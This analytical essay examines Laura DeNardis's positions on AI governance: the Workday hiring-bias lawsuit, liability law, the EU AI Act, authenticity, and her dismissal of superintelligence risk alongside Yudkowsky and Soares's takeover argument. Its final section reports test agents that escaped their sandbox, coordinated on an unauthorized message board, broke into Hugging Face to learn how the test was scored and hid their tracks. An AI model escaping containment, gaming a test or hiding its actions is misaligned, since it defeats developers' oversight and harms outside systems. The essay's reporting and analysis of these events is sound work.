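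The case is undecided. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined the collective. The plaintiffs have since asked for class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Mobley sued Workday, the vendor, although the questioner also took the case to mean that employers answer for bias in the AI they use. Employers may well be liable for it under ordinary discrimination law. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each employer switches the features on and decides whom to reject. The court has so far been unwilling to end the case on that ground. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool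 to Proceed* explains that Workday could count as the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly handed it their job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin went further in June 2026 on the claims under California law. She held that an agent's liability under that law depends on its own conduct, not on whether its customers are liable. These rulings determine only what the plaintiffs may try to prove.

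Proving it is harder, and the case shows a weakness in testing as a form of accountability. Workday has tested its tools for bias. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe a ruling of 29 May 2026 that lets Workday keep the data secret because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. They recommend that other companies set up their testing in the same way. This legal privilege has some merit, since a company that had to give every result to its opponents might choose not to test, but it means that outsiders learn only that a test took place.

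The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. The court held that Workday doesn't control that data, but some of the third parties the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to get it from Workday. In November Workday argued that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age at all, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained contained no ages.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This shows that rejection alone is not evidence of a biased tool, but older applicants may still have been rejected or ignored at higher rates by the 112 employers.

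New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The required audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so they would not have tested the age discrimination claim that the 15,000 people have joined.

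### Liability

DeNardis writes on page 118 of the 2020 book that "liability is an area in need of regulatory clarity", and five years later she still listed it among the unsolved problems of AI. She is more definite about online intermediaries, such as social networks, which have traditionally been immune from liability for what their users post. On page 223 she argues that ending this immunity would discourage innovation and risk-taking. Hill replies that ending it "might unlock the current non-competitive situation".

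Hill's reply could be right but is doubtful, because the largest platforms can best afford the lawyers and moderators that liability would require. DeNardis's worry makes sense for a company that hosts billions of posts it didn't write. It applies much less to a company whose own model wrote the text or scored the applicant, and hardly at all to the maker of a faulty brake. She could support shielding the first company from liability while holding the other two responsible.

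In the United States, courts are deciding much of this case by case. Vogel told the panel that courts would have to decide, for example, whether AI is a product or a service, which affects whether someone it injures must prove negligence. Private lawsuits over discrimination now matter more than they did. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that in April 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, the legal theory behind Mobley's case. Under that theory, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because of its effects. Some states, however, are adding protections. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

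The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update that would have kept the product safe.

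This provides much of the clarity DeNardis asked for, at least for the physical harms that worry her most. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination alone, so it doesn't help a rejected job applicant. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make other claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

The EU's AI Act is supposed to prevent such harms. It classes hiring tools as high-risk and requires their providers to examine training data for bias, keep records and design for human oversight. Vogel told the panel that a company without humans in the loop was already violating the Act. That was wrong, because the oversight duty covers only high-risk systems and had not begun to apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to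 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Until the duties for hiring tools apply, a European applicant who suspects a biased tool has to rely on ordinary discrimination law and on the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

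## Which AI problems should come first

When DeNardis became director of the Center for Digital Ethics in 2023, she told Georgetown University that the center's goal was to influence "the design and governance decisions that will shape human experience". This goal follows from her earlier argument that engineers are also governing when they design technology.

The idea for the center did not come from DeNardis. In Georgetown University's *A Center on Digital Ethics*, the provost compared it to the university's Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which helped found bioethics, and imagined organizations employing digital ethicists the way hospitals employ bioethicists. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a company that rents an AI model may never meet the people who trained it, whereas a hospital's ethicist can talk to the doctors who will treat the patient.

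### What she teaches

Most of the center's visible work under DeNardis is teaching. According to Georgetown University's *Leading the conversation on technology, ethics, and society*, the undergraduate program has 80 students and offers a concentration, a computer science major and a minor. The university scheduled her new course, "The Problem of AI: Emerging Governance Flashpoints in Artificial Intelligence", for fall 2026. Its announcements predate the semester, so they don't confirm that the course ran.

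The title alludes to "The Problem of God", a course that every Georgetown undergraduate takes. The title is also used for a category of courses. According to Georgetown University's *New Certificate Program Prepares Students to Use AI Critically and Responsibly*, students earn the new AI certificate by taking one course on the problem of AI, one on the science and one on applications. DeNardis teaches in the first category but doesn't speak for everyone who teaches in it.

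The same caution applies to the center. The Center for Digital Ethics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics* warns that AI could entrench "oppressive hierarchies" and threaten workers' livelihoods and power, and names three people who research these questions. Will Fleisher works on fairness and on whether people can understand what an algorithm does. Amanda Levendowski works on copyright, including how it affects bias in AI. The third is DeNardis, whose entries are two panels and a policy briefing at a Senate office building in September 2023.

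Her colleagues also disagree with her about where AI is going. Georgetown University's *How the College of Arts & Sciences Is Approaching AI Ethically and Responsibly* describes a March 2026 panel at which DeNardis expected AI to keep growing and transforming people's lives. The computer scientist Lisa Singh thought the current generation of AI had already made its core changes to society. Mark Fisher, who studies democratic thought, worried that people who let AI satisfy their desires would become passive, which could open the way to authoritarianism. DeNardis warned against thinking of AI only as language models, since it is already used in fields from cybersecurity to drug discovery.

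Military AI is a smaller part of her public work. In July 2024 she discussed its governance with the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military, according to the Center for Digital Ethics' *All News and Announcements*. She does not seem to have published a position on autonomous weapons. Her theory would suggest treating such a weapon as a cyber-physical system, with a sensor, a decision and an actuator that fires, and asking who designed each part. That approach does not settle whether a machine should ever choose a target.

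### Authenticity

DeNardis has said much more about authenticity. In an address to new students in August 2024, she called it a value "at the core of most cyber security concerns", according to the Center for Digital Ethics' *CDE director Laura DeNardis delivers 2024 Convocation address to new GU students*. She is also writing a book on the subject, *The Authenticity Crisis: A Guide to Living in an Artificial World*. It was under contract with MIT Press in spring 2026 and does not seem to have been published since.

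DeNardis gave the Council on Foreign Relations panel an example from her classroom. She had asked her cybersecurity students to make deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made imitations, in teams for audio, image, video and text. The audio team cloned her voice and had it invite everyone to a reality series called "Dancing with DeNardis". Hearing it made her think she would never again use voice recognition to get into a bank account.

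The bank needs to establish who is calling, and security engineers have good tools for this kind of problem. With a digital signature, for example, the sender's computer combines a message with a secret number, called a private key, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. If someone alters a single word, the check fails. An irrigation valve that accepts only signed commands will reject a forged one. The signature proves that someone with the key signed exactly these words, but not that the words are true or that a human wrote them.

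Her claim about "most" security concerns is plausible if those concerns include weak passwords, which let an intruder pass as the owner. It fits other attacks less well, such as Mirai, which would have worked even if every hijacked camera had identified itself accurately.

DeNardis also uses "authenticity" in a more personal sense. She told the students that it matters for their well-being and relationships, and that students rank it even above changing the world. On the panel she described creating a chatbot to befriend and finding the conversation "meaningless" and "vacuous", though she sometimes caught herself feeling that it was talking to her. She worries about young people who think such a friend is real. Signatures don't help here, because the user may already know that the friend is a machine and prefer it anyway.

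Proving that someone is human can also conflict with privacy, which DeNardis considers necessary for other rights. A website that requires a passport to keep out bots also excludes dissidents and anonymous sources. Some systems can confirm that a user is a person without revealing which person, but whoever issues the credential still gains power over who gets access. The questions DeNardis asks about power in other infrastructure therefore apply to these systems too.

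### Her answer on superintelligence

None of this work is about AI causing human extinction. The subject came up at the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2025, when Nelson Cunningham, formerly of the State Department, cited *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He called its argument "chilling" and asked how governance could stop AI from taking control.

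DeNardis replied that "dystopian arguments" of this kind are "really problematic" and "not helping us at all". She said anyone who really believed them should be doing nothing but trying to stop AI. But she said the same technologies are doing "amazing things", such as the drug discovery her medical school colleagues work on, and that these arguments distract from the future of work, liability, intellectual property, and the safety design that engineers should build into systems.

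The case for this view is strong. Stopping AI would also harm people, including patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived two years earlier. The problems on her list already affect people, so a government can try a rule, see whether it helps and change it, which is very hard to do for an event that has never happened. Delay is also harmful because companies are making design choices now that will be expensive to reverse. She didn't make all of these arguments on the panel, but they fit her view of design as governance.

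She listed the problems as questions and did not rank them. She said most about intellectual property, asking who owns a screenplay, a song or a book that AI helped to make, and noting that some former "copyright maximalists" have become minimalists. By then, American courts had settled only the easy case, in which a machine is the sole author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that such a work can't be registered for copyright. That ruling doesn't cover most writers who use AI, because they contribute to the work themselves.

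### Italy's ban and the letter

DeNardis gave two examples of people trying to stop AI, and neither fits very well. One was that Italy "initially banned large language models", but what Italy's data protection authority did was temporarily stop OpenAI from processing Italian users' data at the end of March 2023, which took ChatGPT offline there. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, produced inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT came back about a month later, after OpenAI had published more information, let people object to training on their data and added an age check.

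The Italian case is a much better example of DeNardis's argument that notice and consent fail when companies collect data on a huge scale. Fear of superintelligence had nothing to do with the case. It also shows that a regulator can suspend one product and let it return under conditions, without trying to stop a whole technology.

Her other example was a letter signed by 30,000 people who wanted to slow AI down. She probably meant *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on catastrophic risks, published in March 2023. It asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but said this was not a pause on AI development in general. It also called for liability for harm that AI causes, ways to tell real content from synthetic, and institutions to cope with economic disruption. DeNardis could have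 supported most of these proposals.

### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares do want to stop. Cunningham told the panel that they define superintelligence as roughly human intelligence, but they mean something well beyond it, an AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers don't write a modern AI's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training.
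2. Many different goals could produce that good behavior, so the system may end up pursuing something nobody intended.
3. A superintelligence would be very good at getting what it pursued, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, including those people need to live.
4. People could not correct the mistake afterwards, because a system that much more capable would prevent them.

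They conclude that governments should agree to halt the race to superintelligence worldwide, monitor the advanced chips needed to build it, and be willing to use force to uphold the agreement.

DeNardis's point about medicine doesn't answer this, because if the argument is right, the patients would die along with everyone else. A halt could also allow some of the research she has in mind to continue. In 2020, researchers at MIT found the antibiotic candidate halicin with a small model trained to predict which molecules kill bacteria, and a ban on building superintelligence would not affect such a model. But general-purpose models now do scientific work too, so a halt would slow some medical progress, probably more each year.

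DeNardis also told the panel that it is "really important to remember that it's a machine", and that science fiction has shaped how people talk about AI. The reminder is good advice about chatbot friends, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the machine having feelings or hating anyone, just as a chess program can win without wanting to humiliate its opponent.

The second step is probably the weakest. Showing that training could produce unintended goals doesn't show that it will, or that those goals will be so far from the intended ones that everyone dies. Someone who doubts this step can still think the danger is serious, but with much less certainty than the book's title expresses.

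### Does believing in the risk mean calling for a halt?

Many people hold that intermediate view, and they have chosen very different responses. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the effort to make models pursue what people intend, at Anthropic, a company that builds the models. In September 2026 he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks people like Hubinger are making a mistake by working at such companies, and in October he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and he addressed the Security Council in September, as Hendrix (2026) notes in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*.

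Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. Hendrix (2026) discusses Amodei's post "We Must Pace the Frontier" in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* DeNardis would recognize the question in Hendrix's title from her work on private governance, since a company near the front has an interest in a pace that keeps it there.

People who fear the same thing can disagree about what to do, as some invented numbers show. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent. A campaign for a halt has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, and success would cut the risk to 1 percent. The campaign's expected benefit is 0.05 × 9, or 0.45 percentage points. If safety research would reliably reduce the risk by a full point, research is the better use of that person's time. Now suppose the person puts the risk at 95 percent and thinks safety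 research is hopeless. The same campaign's expected benefit is 0.05 × 94, or 4.7 points, so the campaign is the better choice.

So DeNardis is right about Yudkowsky and Soares, who are close to the second case, but wrong that a halt is "the only thing" a believer could consistently pursue. Her remark is still a partly fair criticism of people who build these systems. Nobody would let an airline fly with a 10 percent chance of killing all its passengers. The usual reply is that other companies would carry on if one stopped. That may be true, but it is a reason for an agreement that binds all of them.

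DeNardis's fellow panelists took the risk of extinction more seriously than she did, but they didn't want a halt. Miriam Vogel proposed a "yes, and" approach, in which extinction "shouldn't be minimized" but "shouldn't take precedence". Vogel's book treats it as one of nine categories of risk, along with privacy, job losses, environmental damage and others. This is sensible for most companies, because an employer that uses a chatbot can do little about superintelligence. It works less well for the few companies trying to build superintelligence, because they can compensate people after a privacy breach but not after an extinction.

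Vinh Nguyen said that "we don't know the pathway to super intelligence" and that core security problems remain barely solved. He proposed securing the foundations first, so that people can contain a dangerous system and limit its "blast radius". This is the best of the panel's answers, because the work is useful even if superintelligence never arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that containment designed for today's systems won't hold something much smarter than its designers. Nguyen gave no reason to think it would hold, but he said people would have no chance of managing such a system without it.

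### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim about distraction is easier to test, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). After preregistering their plans, they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society or emphasized its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

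People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Across the experiments, participants were already much more worried about the immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. It is less relevant to DeNardis's concern, which seems to be about what experts and policymakers work on. A voter can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a legislative committee can't use the same hour for hearings on both superintelligence and liability. A survey taken just after people read some headlines also can't show the effect of years of such headlines.

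The EU's AI Act, a rough guide to how lawmakers behave, covers both hiring tools and the most powerful general-purpose models, so concern about one did not keep the other out of the law. The EU has since delayed the duties for hiring tools but not those for general-purpose models. The European Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, so the delay is not clear evidence that one concern distracted lawmakers from the other. Different AI problems also appear in the news together. In September 2026, when fear of AI "doomsday" was at a peak, Hendrix's account of the week's headlines included Iran's use of an Anthropic model to target warships and a possible attempt to make biological weapons. That account does not mention jobs or copyright, so DeNardis may be right about those.

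### When agents got out

DeNardis gave her answer eight months before the clearest failure of control so far. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents with reduced safeguards when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) summarizes the investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Slabe describes the attack as an effort by the agents to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. METR's August report found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

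OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions that nobody had noticed. They occurred in environments that staff had left unsealed because of "a misunderstanding". Meta disclosed a similar case.

These events support part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because the agents coordinated to pursue success in a way their developers had not intended. The events don't support the whole argument, since breaking into a website to find out how a test is scored is very far from killing everyone, and OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards. Nguyen's advice looks better than it did in 2025, because the failure at Anthropic was a basic lapse in containment, just the kind he warned about.

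Loss of control has become one of the present problems that DeNardis wanted people to focus on. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. No court has decided whether that is true. The case is awkward for DeNardis because it combines two items from her list, liability and safety design, with the danger she called a distraction from them. Slabe wants to go further and create a new corporate crime for preventable harm by AI agents.

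DeNardis does not seem to have commented publicly on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. At the Georgetown panel in March, before it happened, she hoped that "reasonable governance frameworks" would address AI's safety challenges. In the abstract for her 2026 Bahá'í Chair Annual Lecture at the University of Maryland, she asks who is responsible when autonomous technologies cause harm, and what cyber governance means "when hacks are no longer carried out by humans". That wording would fit the Hugging Face attack, but she had already raised the subject in 2025, when Chinese hackers used Claude. People chose the targets in that case, whereas nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.
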